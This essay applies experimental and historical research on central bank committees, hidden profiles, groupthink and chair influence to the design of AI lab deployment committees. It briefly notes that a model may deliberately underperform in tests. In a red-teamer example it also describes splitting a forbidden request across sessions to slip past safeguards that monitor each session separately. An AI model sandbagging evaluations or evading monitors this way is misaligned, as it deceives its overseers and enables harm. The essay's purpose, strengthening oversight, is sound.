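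In the second game, players set the interest rate of a simulated economy for twenty periods, trying to keep unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. Early in each game, demand rose or fell permanently, and players had to spot this among random fluctuations. Individuals first moved the rate in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Individual scores varied about twice as much as group scores. The groups' greater consistency may be the most useful finding for a lab, since one terrible release could outweigh many good ones.

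Groups did better than individuals, but by much less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest. In both games, students playing alone got the direction right 84.3% of the time. If five such people erred independently, their majority would be right 97% of the time. The actual groups were right about 90% of the time, which is less than half that improvement. Shared evidence probably explains much of the shortfall, because everyone in a group watched the same draws or the same economy, and an unlucky run could mislead them all. In the urn game, once three or four members agreed, the others also usually went along immediately.

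In the urn game, groups answered an average of 6.6 draws after the change and individuals 6.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blinder and Morgan had expected groups to be slower. The number of draws measures how much data players wanted, though, and Blinder and Morgan are sure that groups took longer by the clock. A lab can infer that a committee need not ask for more test results than one person would, but it should still expect the committee to take longer to decide.

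The voting rule made almost no difference either. In the urn game, groups were right in 89.2% of rounds when they decided by majority and in 89.5% when they had to be unanimous. This fits Goeree and Yariv's finding that voting rules matter less when people can talk first. But every student received the group's score, so nobody had a reason to hold out. The result doesn't show that a unanimity rule would be harmless on a committee whose members disagree about how much risk to accept.

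In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) tried to find out where the gain comes from. They had 170 students at the London School of Economics play a similar interest-rate game in 34 committees of five. Each student played four rounds alone, eight on a committee and four more alone. In the committee rounds, everyone entered an interest rate, the computer applied the median, and members saw one another's votes but not who cast them. The average score was 41 alone and 68 on a committee. A near-ideal rule with full information about the economy would have scored 85.

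Committees may score higher than individuals because voting overrides a few bad players. To test this, Lombardelli and colleagues compared each committee with its median member, the third best of the five when playing alone. In the last four rounds, committees scored 12.9 points more than their median members and 17 points more than the average student, who scored 51. Overriding the worst players therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute the rest to members pooling their judgment and learning from one another's votes.

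This probably overstates the effect of learning, and some of the 12.9 points is likely to be another benefit of voting. Even a middling player makes random mistakes, and taking the median in every period cancels many of them even if nobody learns anything. Scores also fell as soon as students went back to playing alone, although they kept whatever they had learned.

Surprisingly, the study found that discussion didn't help. Committees that could talk scored 67 on average, and those that could not scored 69, a gap small enough to be chance. Members could already learn a good deal from the votes, and some groups talked only about which rate to set and never about how the economy worked. Earlier trials on Bank of England staff had suggested that discussion helps, so it may be more useful among experts. But a lab's committee may gain little from meeting once members have seen one another's verdicts.

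Economists also dispute how much discussion adds on real committees. *Reading the Room with AI* describes two views. One is that members arrive together at interpretations none of them has alone, and the other is that the committee itself adds little to what its staff already know. The paper suggests that both can be right, because the first view is about the discussion and the second is about what the committee publishes afterwards. If so, a chief executive who receives only a one-line recommendation may miss the discussion, which is the most valuable part of the committee's work.

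Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Groups again did better than individuals without waiting for more data.

| Experiment | Students | Group size | Average score alone | Average score in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | 100 | 5 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Interest rates, Princeton | 100 | 5 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
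| Interest rates, LSE | 170 | 5 | 41 | 68 |
| Interest rates, Berkeley | 252 | 4 or 8 | 81.1 | 86.6 |

The LSE result looks much larger than the others mainly because of the scoring. Players there lost 40 points for each percentage point by which they missed a target, compared with 10 in the American versions. The improvement in how closely players hit their two targets combined was roughly 0.3 percentage points at Princeton, 0.55 at Berkeley and 0.7 at the LSE.

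The LSE committees did no better than whichever member turned out to be best in the final solo rounds, but they did better than every other member. This gives some support to letting a lab's best judge decide alone, but a lab that can't tell in advance who that will be is safer with a committee.

### How many members

At Berkeley, groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four. The larger groups happened to have slightly better players, and once Blinder and Morgan allowed for this, the difference fell to 1.3 points. After they also allowed for the skill of each group's best player, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Blinder and Morgan suggest that larger groups scored more partly because they changed the interest rate slightly less often, but the penalties these groups avoided come to only about a tenth of the 1.3 points.

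One would expect a small gain from people who share evidence. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, four members are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and eight to only 1.8.

Members may also work less hard as a committee grows. Sibert (2006), in *Central Banking by Committee*, reviews studies in which people made less effort in larger groups, unless others could identify and evaluate each person's contribution. Maier, in *How Central Banks Take Decisions*, describes an experiment in which 189 people read material for a later decision. Those who expected to decide alone remembered more of it than those who expected to decide in a group. Members of a deployment committee face a similar temptation to skim a long Safeguards Report, since each can hope that a colleague has read it closely.

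Blinder doubts that this is a serious problem at central banks, because setting interest rates is probably the most important thing members do. But Gai (2023) argues in *The Governance of Monetary Policy* that most members are also thinking beyond the committee, since they typically move on to more successful and interesting roles. A lab has more reason to worry than a central bank. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, are leaders from across the company, and reviewing releases is presumably only a small part of their work.

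The discussion-paper version of *Central Banking by Committee* concludes that the ideal monetary policy committee may not have many more than five members. Maier writes that members participate less and become less satisfied when a group grows beyond seven to nine, and that groups of more than twelve find it hard to interact at all. Much of this evidence comes from small studies of tasks other than monetary policy. In one, 24 groups of two to seven male students discussed analytical problems, and groups of five did best.

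*Too Many Cooks?* (Berger and Nitsch, 2010) compared inflation under committees of different sizes, using records of 33 central banks from 1960 to 2006. After controlling for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends, it found that inflation was lowest when committees had about five to nine members. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because a country often changes its committee as part of a wider reform. In 1997, for instance, Britain created the Bank of England's committee and also gave the Bank control over interest rates, which may itself have lowered inflation.

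Five members is a sensible starting point for a deployment committee whose members all read the same reports. Blinder and Morgan point out that everyone in their groups did the same job, and that extra members probably add more when each has a separate task. A lab that made different members responsible for biology, cybersecurity and safeguards could justify seven or nine, and would also more easily notice when one of them had not done the work.

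### Which findings carry over to a release

Central bank committees are most like deployment committees when their members interpret shared evidence. According to Blinder, virtually all the data that matter for interest rates are common knowledge. Members still disagree because they differ in their preferences, models of the economy, forecasts and ways of making a hard decision. The differences other than preferences can help a group decide better than its members would alone, and AI researchers have similar differences. The finding that groups interpret the same evidence more accurately than individuals should therefore also hold when a deployment committee judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and how well its safeguards work.

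However, the urn and the simulated economy were noisy but not deceptive, whereas a model may deliberately underperform in tests. Outside economists also see most of the data a central bank uses, so they can check its reading of the economy. A lab keeps much of its evidence private, so outsiders are less likely to catch a mistake that every committee member makes.

Central bankers can also correct their mistakes more easily than labs, which can't fully reverse a release. The FOMC meets about every six weeks and can reverse a bad decision at its next meeting, although Gai warns that even small errors may take a long time to put right. The urn game is the better guide for release decisions because players could not take back an answer. Groups were still more accurate than individuals in that game.

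The improvement with practice is less likely to carry over to AI labs. Students in the LSE game saw the results of every decision within moments, and their average solo score rose from 23 in the first round to 53 in the last. Maier cites a study by Kocher and Sutter which found that groups learn faster than individuals but are not smarter in themselves. If that is right, a committee loses part of its advantage when it gets little feedback. A lab soon learns whether outsiders can defeat a safeguard, but may never learn how close a release came to causing a catastrophe.

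A lab also should not rely on a committee to slow down a rushed launch. In the urn game, players gained 60 times as much from a correct answer as they lost by waiting for one more draw, yet Blinder and Morgan believe players still tended to answer too soon. Groups waited barely longer than individuals.

Real committees may be slower to change course than student groups. *Collective versus individual Decision-Making* (Ruge-Murcia and Riboni, 2017) studied a 2010 law in Israel that moved interest-rate decisions from the central bank's governor to a committee. The results suggest that the committee had a stronger bias towards the status quo, and Gai reports that rate changes became fewer and smaller. This evidence comes from one country, where other economic conditions may also have changed. In an AI lab, the effect of this bias would depend on what members see as the status quo. It would make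 a hasty release less likely if the rules make holding the default, but a hold less likely if everyone already expects to launch on a set date.

The difference in independence is more damaging to the comparison. The US president appoints the Federal Reserve's governors, with the Senate's consent, for staggered 14-year terms (Vandenbussche, 2006, *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design*), while OpenAI's leadership appoints the company's safety advisers for one year at a time. Some central banks are less well protected than the Federal Reserve. In 2006 the governor of the Bank of England appointed two of the nine committee members, after consulting the finance minister, but another four came from outside the Bank. The committee at China's central bank was more like a lab's, because it only gave advice and the government chose its members.

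None of these laboratory experiments included comparable pressure. Gershoni (2021), in *Individual vs. group decision-making*, notes that the vast majority of the evidence on groups comes from laboratories and so does not reflect professional incentives or career concerns. The experimenters paid students for good decisions, and no student risked a job by disagreeing. Members of a lab's committee may worry about reappointment or want the launch to succeed. A majority vote can't correct for a pressure that most members feel, so the finding that groups override bad judgment applies only to mistakes that most members don't share.

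In the experiments, whatever the group decided was also carried out, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. A chief executive who overrides the committee every time they disagree will be no more accurate than without it. The measured gains therefore suggest what a lab might achieve if its chief executive usually follows the committee's advice.

Blinder and Morgan note that their groups had a single agreed goal, faced no crises and had to figure something out rather than decide what was right. Their results therefore offer little evidence about how to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable. Blinder argues that a central bank's legal mandate should settle such questions of value in advance, so that even "a team of Keynesian dentists" could do the technical work. The Federal Reserve's mandate is too vague for that, because it includes both stable prices and maximum employment,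 and the Fed's members interpret it differently.

OpenAI's committee is in a similar position, since its framework gives no figure for acceptable risk. If the board set one before each review, the committee's task would be much closer to the one groups did well at.

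## Groupthink and information that members keep to themselves

Members of a deployment committee often know facts that the rest of the group lacks, unlike players in the urn and interest-rate games. An engineer may know about a failed test that isn't in the Safeguards Report, and the committee can use that knowledge only if the engineer mentions it. Groups tend to overlook what only one or two members know. The evidence for this simpler failure is much better than the evidence for groupthink, which people tend to blame when a unanimous committee turns out to be wrong. Researchers have struggled to confirm that groupthink exists in the form its inventor described.

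### Five routes to a unanimous vote

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1971. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) summarises and criticises his theory that members of a close-knit group want to agree so badly that they stop examining their decision and choose poorly. According to Janis, the risk is highest when the group is under stress and cut off from outsiders, when its leader pushes one option, when it has no methodical procedure, or when its members have similar backgrounds. He listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted, stereotype their opponents, put pressure on dissenters, censor themselves and believe that everyone agrees. Some also act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group.

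Suppose a coding model is two days from its planned launch, and all five members of a committee vote to release it. Nobody can tell from the vote alone how they came to agree.

| Reason for agreement | Before the meeting | During the meeting | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | All five favour release after reading sound reports | They compare reasons and find no fault | All five still favour release |
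| Rational herding | Three have doubts | They hear two colleagues favour release and trust their judgment | All five think release is probably right |
| Conformity under pressure | Three have doubts | They keep quiet to avoid trouble | The same three still have doubts |
| Group polarization | All five lean towards release | They give one another more reasons for it | All five are more confident |
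| Groupthink | Some have doubts | The group explains away a warning, and one member keeps a worried tester out of the room | All five believe in the release and think nobody doubted it |

Members can follow earlier speakers despite their own doubts, even when nobody pressures them and they reason well. Suppose five members speak in turn, each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If the first two favour release, the odds that the model is safe are 16 to 1. The third member privately doubts that it is safe, which cuts the odds to 4 to 1, so that member sensibly votes for release anyway. The last two do the same. The committee votes five to nil for release, but the result reflects the judgment of only the first two members.

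Polarization can be reasonable too. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people each know five arguments for one option and four against. Each person knows one argument for the option that the other two don't. After pooling their arguments, all three know seven for and four against, and they should be more confident. The shift is a mistake only if members count a repeated argument as new evidence.

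A lab could separate some of these cases by collecting private verdicts before and after the meeting. If members conformed, their public votes would differ from their private verdicts afterwards. Herding and groupthink would both change members' private verdicts, so to tell them apart the lab would also have to ask members why they changed their minds. If everyone had read the same misleading report, the verdicts would look the same as if the evidence were good, because members would agree without any social influence.

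### The evidence for groupthink

Janis built the theory of groupthink from historical cases. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that he compared four American fiascoes with two successes. The fiascoes were the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the invasion of North Korea, the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the escalation in Vietnam. The successes were the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Janis later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered the best example. But he knew how each case had ended before he looked for symptoms, and after a disaster it is usually possible to find someone who kept quiet. Most of the cases that supported the theory were also the ones he had used to develop it.

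In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues tried a stricter method. They rated ten cases on a standard set of descriptions of how a group works, and compared each case with the pattern groupthink should produce. Their ratings confirmed Janis's classification of the seven original cases. However, groupthink was strongly linked only to faults in a group's structure and procedures. Its links to stress and to cohesion, the closeness Janis thought essential, were weak. The ratings relied on books whose authors knew the outcomes, so hindsight may still have influenced the ratings.

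Laboratory studies avoid hindsight, and the eleven that Esser reviewed gave little or no support to the claim about cohesion. An analysis that combined nine experiments found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. The findings on leaders were more consistent. In one study, groups whose leader stated a preferred solution early discussed fewer alternatives and tended to accept that solution. The studies also gave some support to the idea that groups do worse without a methodical procedure. Esser thought it was too early to judge the whole theory, since each study had tested only some of its parts.

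Aldag is much harsher. Janis required practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that cause them and the poor decision-making that follows. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 predictions of the full model in an experiment. Two were confirmed, seven had significant results in the opposite direction, and the other fourteen had no significant support. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few. Esser had argued earlier that groupthink is a syndrome, which one can recognise without finding every symptom. Doctors diagnose many illnesses this way, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since almost any bad decision will show a few of the signs.

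"Groupthink" is therefore a poor diagnosis for a lab to rely on. A lab has no good reason to worry that committee members like one another, or to break up a team that works well. The theory's claims about the leader's influence and the lack of a methodical procedure are better supported, and those two problems are worth fixing whether or not the whole syndrome exists.

Clark McCauley classified six decisions as groupthink. In two of them, on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he found that people agreed in public without being persuaded. In the other four, members came to believe in the decision. A secret ballot might have exposed the doubts in the first two cases, but it would have done nothing in the rest.

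### Hidden profiles

In a hidden profile, the group's combined knowledge favours one option, but each member's own facts favour another. Stasser and Titus created one for psychology students at Miami University in Ohio, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good points, eight neutral and four bad.

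In some groups, every member read all of this. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. In one version, each member also read all of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. The four members of each group still had every fact between them, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ.

Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion didn't correct the bias. In the version that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winning candidate had started with the most supporters or tied for the most. The seven groups that chose A despite divided information had each begun with at least two members who preferred A.

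Stasser and Titus give two reasons why groups can fail to discuss facts that only some members know. People tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A committee of nine then has a 96% chance of hearing a fact that all nine know but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows, and the gap is wider in larger committees.

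Later studies found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of their unique information members pooled, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. Whether members mention a fact at all therefore seems to matter more than how long they discuss it.

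Discussion sometimes helps. In a test reported in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), people who each had only some of the facts were right 12.5% of the time before they talked and 38.5% afterwards. But people who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4% of the time without any discussion.

These experiments probably exaggerate the damage that unshared information does in an ordinary meeting, because the researchers deliberately arranged the facts to mislead. When a member's private knowledge supports the same conclusion as the shared reports, the committee loses little if the member doesn't mention it. Nobody knows how often real committees face a hidden profile, but even if hidden profiles are rare, one could arise in a lab's most important decision.

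### One red-teamer's finding

Suppose one of nine committee members is a red-teamer, someone who attacks the model to find its weaknesses. The other eight have read only the shared reports, and all favour release. As in the earlier example, this makes the odds 81 to 1 that the model is safe. The night before the meeting, the red-teamer discovered that splitting a forbidden request across several sessions gets it past the safeguards.

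If such a discovery is 20 times as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one, the odds that the model is safe fall to about 4 to 1. A lab that requires odds of 99 to 1 should hold the model. But if the red-teamer votes to hold without explaining why, the release passes eight votes to one, above a quota of six. If the red-teamer describes the attack and the others believe it, all nine should vote to hold. Yet the red-teamer may withhold the finding because nobody has reproduced it, or because the committee discusses only what is in the reports.

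A problem is even harder to spot when several members each know only part of it. A red-teamer may know that an attack works only with a hundred sessions, which seems impractical. A product manager may know that the launch version lets customers open thousands. A security engineer may know that the monitoring system checks each session separately. None of them has a serious concern, so a chair who asks for serious concerns will hear nothing. The chair should ask every member for anything relevant that is missing from the reports, however harmless it seems.

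AI reviewers have the same weakness. When Li and colleagues divided the facts among groups of AI agents, the groups averaged 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they failed to ask what the others might know. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a lab that divides a long Safeguards Report among several agents should check that the important details reach the final summary.

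### The Bank of England in 2008 and the Fed in 2021

*Diverse Views in Monetary Policy* (Blanchflower and Levin, 2023) argues that groupthink and the marginalisation of dissenters have impaired central banks' decisions. Its co-author David Blanchflower was an outside member of the Bank of England's committee before the 2008 financial crisis, and he alone dissented to warn that the crisis was coming. The committee's inflation report of August 2008 did not mention the risk of a recession, although Europe had been in recession since April. In October, the major central banks cut interest rates together.

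Blanchflower had told the others what he knew and they voted the proposal down, so this was not a hidden profile. Their agreement may have come from groupthink, or they may have found their own forecast more convincing. The account also comes from the dissenter, and people remember lone dissenters who were right much better than those who were wrong.

In *Changing Governance Practices Seem to Have Reduced the Diversity of Views* (2024), Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, makes a similar argument about the Fed's slow response to rising inflation in 2021. He points out that no voting member dissented between September 2020 and March 2022, while economists outside the Fed disagreed widely. Meetings averaged 0.73 dissents under Ben Bernanke and 0.70 under Janet Yellen, but only 0.31 under Jerome Powell.

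Lacker offers two explanations and calls both conjectures. One is that the Fed's Board of Governors began joining the search for regional Reserve Bank presidents earlier and steered the choice towards people who shared its views. These presidents take turns voting on interest rates. In 2009 just over half of them had published several academic papers on monetary economics or macroeconomics. All but two of those who had done so had left by late 2021, and no president appointed since 2011 had a similar record. Lacker's other explanation is that members came to feel they should not disagree in public.

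The vote counts alone are weak evidence for either. Members of Powell's committee still dissented more than twice as often per meeting as Fed members did from 2000 to 2005. The Bank of England's committee split six to three at several meetings in 2022, and Britain still had very high inflation.

Alternatively, nobody at the Fed may have had a better forecast to hide. Lacker mentions that the Fed overestimated how much spare capacity remained in the labour market. The economist Mickey Levy found surprisingly little variation among committee members' published forecasts. Lacker treats this as a sign that views had become too similar, but the forecasts would also be similar if members relied on the same briefings and the same faulty models. Both explanations can be true, since a committee that recruits similar people will tend to get similar forecasts. The Fed's 2021 transcripts, due soon, should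 show whether members raised doubts in meetings but did not express them in their votes.

If members keep doubts to themselves, the lab needs a better way to draw those doubts out, but if they all believe the same wrong test result, the lab needs different tests.

### Which remedies have worked

Several obvious remedies fail on hidden profiles. Nicholson and colleagues list experiments in which changing the group's size, or making it accountable to an outside audience, improved neither the exchange of information nor the decision. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best option, but their groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing.

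Better facilitation also had disappointing results. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five adults choose a city for a sports event in a ten-minute online chat. Groups had either no help, a reminder to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator that repeatedly prompted quiet members by name.

Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without help. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of those without help. But only 23% of the groups with the facilitator chose the best city, against 31% of those without help, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with the facilitator had counted the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly, but most kept to their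 first preference.

It is therefore better to target members' first preferences. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, described by Nicholson and colleagues, 40% of groups solved the problem when they exchanged facts before saying which option they preferred, compared with 7% when they stated their preferences first. This is the largest improvement among the remedies discussed here, although most groups still failed.

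Committee members are usually advised to write down private estimates before they talk. This prevents herding, because each person commits to a judgment before hearing the others, but it doesn't bring out hidden facts. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment recorded their preferences privately before the discussion, and most of the groups whose members held different information still chose badly. A deployment committee should therefore depart from the IDEA protocol and keep the first estimates sealed until every member has reported what they know.

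Groups have also exchanged information better and made better decisions when told which member knows what. A lab can easily do this by listing on the agenda which member ran or supervised each test.

Disagreement helps more when it is sincere. Nicholson and colleagues cite one experiment in which groups with a dissenting minority exchanged information better and made better decisions. In another, each member was told to argue for a different candidate, and the groups discussed more unshared facts but chose no better. In a 2001 comparison, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters prompted more and better solutions than assigned devil's advocates.

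In 2013 Waddell, Roberto and Yoon reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. They warned that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. A chair should therefore first look for a member with real doubts and give that person time to argue them, and assign an advocate only if no member has any.

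In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, members imagine that their plan has already failed and list the reasons. Nicholson and colleagues, who knew of no earlier experimental test of the technique, tried a similar exercise on groups choosing whom to hire and found that it improved both the exchange of information and the decision. The exercise could suit a release well, because asking how an attack succeeded gives the product manager and the security engineer in the earlier example a reason to mention their harmless-looking facts. But people can always invent a story of disaster, so the committee should use the exercise to find things to check, and not treat the number of stories as evidence against release.

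The case for splitting a committee into separate teams rests mostly on the earlier argument about independent errors, since two teams that never meet can't herd or pressure each other. But if each team has different evidence, the split may create a hidden profile, which the committee needs to avoid. The teams should therefore exchange their full findings before either announces a verdict.

Adding outside members is a common recommendation. Warsh (2016), in *Institutional Design*, lists a mix of insiders and outsiders as a feature of a well-designed monetary policy committee. The evidence comes mainly from case studies, and the Bank of England already had outside members in 2008. Blanchflower and Levin argue that outside members have little influence if they work part-time or have limited access to staff and staff analysis. An outsider on a deployment committee would face the same problem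 if the lab sent only the finished reports. To add anything, that person needs the raw test results and permission to question the red-teamers directly.

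## The influence of the chair and of speaking order

Most of these remedies depend on the chair. A chair who opens the meeting by calling a model ready for release undermines a rule that members must report facts before verdicts. Research on central banks and on advisers to the US drug regulator gives some idea of how much harm this does and what prevents it.

### Three reasons to agree with a chair

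Suppose a chair begins by estimating a 0.5% chance that a model is unsafe, and a member who arrived thinking 3% then says 1%. The member may have lowered the estimate for at least three possible reasons, only one of which makes the committee more accurate.

The member may be anchoring, which means that their estimate moves towards a number they have just heard, even if that number carries no information. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

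The member may also be deferring to the chair's better information, perhaps because the chair spent the previous day with the testers. Or the member may be going along with the chair because the chair has a say in who stays on the committee.

A lab can detect compliance in the same way as other conformity, by collecting private estimates before and after the chair speaks. The member in the example would still privately say 3%. Compliance should also increase as reappointment approaches and decrease when the chair is about to leave. Anchoring and informed deference both change the private estimate, so to tell them apart the lab would have to vary what the chair knows. If members have already seen everything the chair has seen, they have little reason to defer, but they may still anchor. To isolate anchoring, the lab could use old cases and show members a number they know a computer drew at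 random.

Real committees almost never collect such data, so studies of the Federal Reserve can measure a chair's influence much better than they can explain it.

### How much a Federal Reserve chair decides

In *Committee Decisions on Monetary Policy* (2005), Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea used the records of FOMC meetings to work out which interest rate each member favoured under Arthur Burns (chair from 1970 to 1978) and during part of Alan Greenspan's time as chair. They estimated that Burns's view had a weight of roughly 40% to 50% in the committee's decisions, about as much as all the other members' views together.

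Their later article, *The persuasive power of a Committee Chairman* (Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea, 2007), offers some evidence on the reasons. Members named interest rates closer to Burns's when he made his recommendation early in the meeting, which fits anchoring or honest persuasion. But Burns chose when to speak, and he may have spoken early when he expected agreement. Members' responses to him also depended on their personal and political loyalties, which is hard to explain by information alone.

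*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, with 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. At least two research assistants read the transcript of each meeting, and the researchers then decided what interest rate change each participant had wanted. When the chair wanted a rate one percentage point higher, the committee's decision was more than 0.8 points higher. The figure for the other governors was about half that, and for the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks it was lower still. Each time other participants spoke well of a voting member, on balance, that member's figure rose slightly, by about 0.02.

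Members who lost the argument rarely voted against the result. A preference one percentage point away from the committee's raised the chance of a dissent by only about six percentage points. Howes and colleagues also found that members who dissented had less influence on later decisions, and that the loss grew with each dissent. They interpret this as punishment, but it may partly reflect members' views moving away from the committee's, which would lead them both to dissent more and to get their way less.

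Chairs at other central banks also nearly always win the vote, even where open disagreement is common. Claussen, Matsen and colleagues (2011) counted the votes at three of these banks in *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance*.

| Central bank | Period | Meetings | Meetings with dissent | Chair outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 1997–2010 | 157 | 93 | 2 |
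| Bank of Japan | 1998–2010 | 201 | 97 | 0 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 1999–2010 | 98 | 33 | 0 |

A chair who never loses a vote may still have little freedom. Suppose the chair wants to raise the interest rate by half a percentage point, but the median member, whose vote decides the majority, will accept only a quarter. The chair proposes a quarter and wins. The record shows the committee following its chair, although the chair gave up half of the intended increase. Gary Richardson, the Federal Reserve's first official historian, raises this objection to the transcript study, suggesting that chairs gauge members' views for weeks or months before a vote and adjust their own position (KSMU, 2026).

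Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, modeled this objection. In their model, the chair makes a proposal, and if the committee rejects it, the median member has some probability of making the next one. The higher that probability, the more the chair has to concede in the first proposal. They fitted the model to the Fed's decisions from 1974 to 2008, under five chairs, and compared it with one in which the chair dictates the decision. The model with shared power fit the decisions better under every chair, including Greenspan.

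Their earlier comparison, *Monetary policy by committee: Consensus, chairman dominance, or simple majority?* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010), covered five central banks, including the Fed. They tested four rules: a chair who dictates, a chair who controls the agenda, a simple majority, and a consensus rule that requires a supermajority for any change. The consensus rule fitted best at all five banks. Ruge-Murcia (2022), in *How do central banks make decisions?*, found that Canada's central bank also behaves as if its chair shares power with the median member.

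These results conflict less than they seem. Chappell, Howes and their colleagues measured the preferences people stated in meetings, and Riboni and Ruge-Murcia argue that a chair's stated preference already allows for what the others will accept. A Fed chair probably has far more influence than any other member but can't move far from the middle of the committee.

A Fed chair compromises because a proposal needs a majority, but OpenAI's rules let the chair of its Safety Advisory Group settle the group's decisions without one. Studies of the Fed may therefore understate how far a chair with that power could depart from the members' views.

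### Following the member who was right last time

Some deference on the FOMC does seem to go to people who know more. *Policy by Committee* (Laarits, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the arguments members made at 365 meetings from 1976 to 2019. About 82% of the arguments relied on information available to everyone, such as government statistics and staff analysis. Members disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about how the economy works, and they kept those beliefs for years.

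The committee gave more weight to members whose forecasts had recently done well. A member whose forecasts fitted the latest data one standard deviation better than usual was somewhat more likely to agree with the final decision (by 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations) and three to six percentage points less likely to dissent. That drop in dissent is large, given that the average dissent rate was only 6.9%. One would expect this pattern if members defer to better information, but not if they only fear the chair.

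Laarits and colleagues warn that a committee of this kind may overreact to recent data, and that a little stubbornness can improve its decisions. The danger of overreacting is greater for a lab, because recent data provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one member thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks 0.1%. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would favour the second member's estimate by a factor of only 1.2, but in a meeting that member will probably seem to have been right twenty times in a row.

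### Groups with and without a leader

If chairs owe their influence to better judgment, a group should do better when led by the member with the best judgment. Blinder and Morgan tested this in the Berkeley version of their interest-rate game. In half of the 42 sessions, the student who had scored highest when playing alone led the group. That student announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double points. On average, the leaders had scored 10.8 points more than the other members of their groups.

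Groups with a leader did no better than groups without one. They scored 0.8 points lower, or 0.2 points lower after adjusting for the players' ability, and neither difference was statistically significant. Leaders didn't make groups faster or more accurate in their first move either. The members' average ability predicted a group's score much better than the leader's ability did.

Blinder and Morgan were surprised by the result and give several reasons for caution. Ties were rare, so the casting vote hardly mattered. Some appointed leaders may have been passive, and strong leaders may have emerged in groups without an appointed one. The students also had only 90 minutes together, too little time for a leader to earn much respect. As in the other laboratory games, nobody's career was at stake, so the experiment can't show what happens when members have a reason to please the chair. Still,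 the experiment suggests that a lab shouldn't expect much from making a committee's cleverest member its chair if the committee is otherwise unchanged.

### The case for a strong chair

A committee needs someone to set the agenda, end unproductive discussions and answer for the result. Claussen and colleagues add a less obvious argument, based on overconfidence. In their model, each member receives a noisy signal about the right interest rate and shares it with the others, and all members want the same outcome. If they judged the quality of their own information correctly, they would all reach the same conclusion and it wouldn't matter who had the power to decide.

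Overconfident members still disagree after hearing one another. On a committee with n other members, a member who overrates the precision of their own signal by a factor of k gives that signal a weight of k/(n + k). On a committee of nine, the right weight is one ninth, but a member who thinks their signal is four times as precise as it is gives it a weight of one third. Their estimate is then only as good as one based on six independent signals, although they believe it is as good as one based on twelve.

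The chair in this model also has a staff, and so knows more than the other members. Members give that knowledge too little weight, which is a reason to give the chair extra power. But an overconfident chair also gives the staff's advice too little weight, which is a reason to let the committee refuse extreme proposals. In simulations, the best amount of power for the chair rose with overconfidence at first and then fell. It was also greater when the chair had more staff and smaller when the committee had more members.

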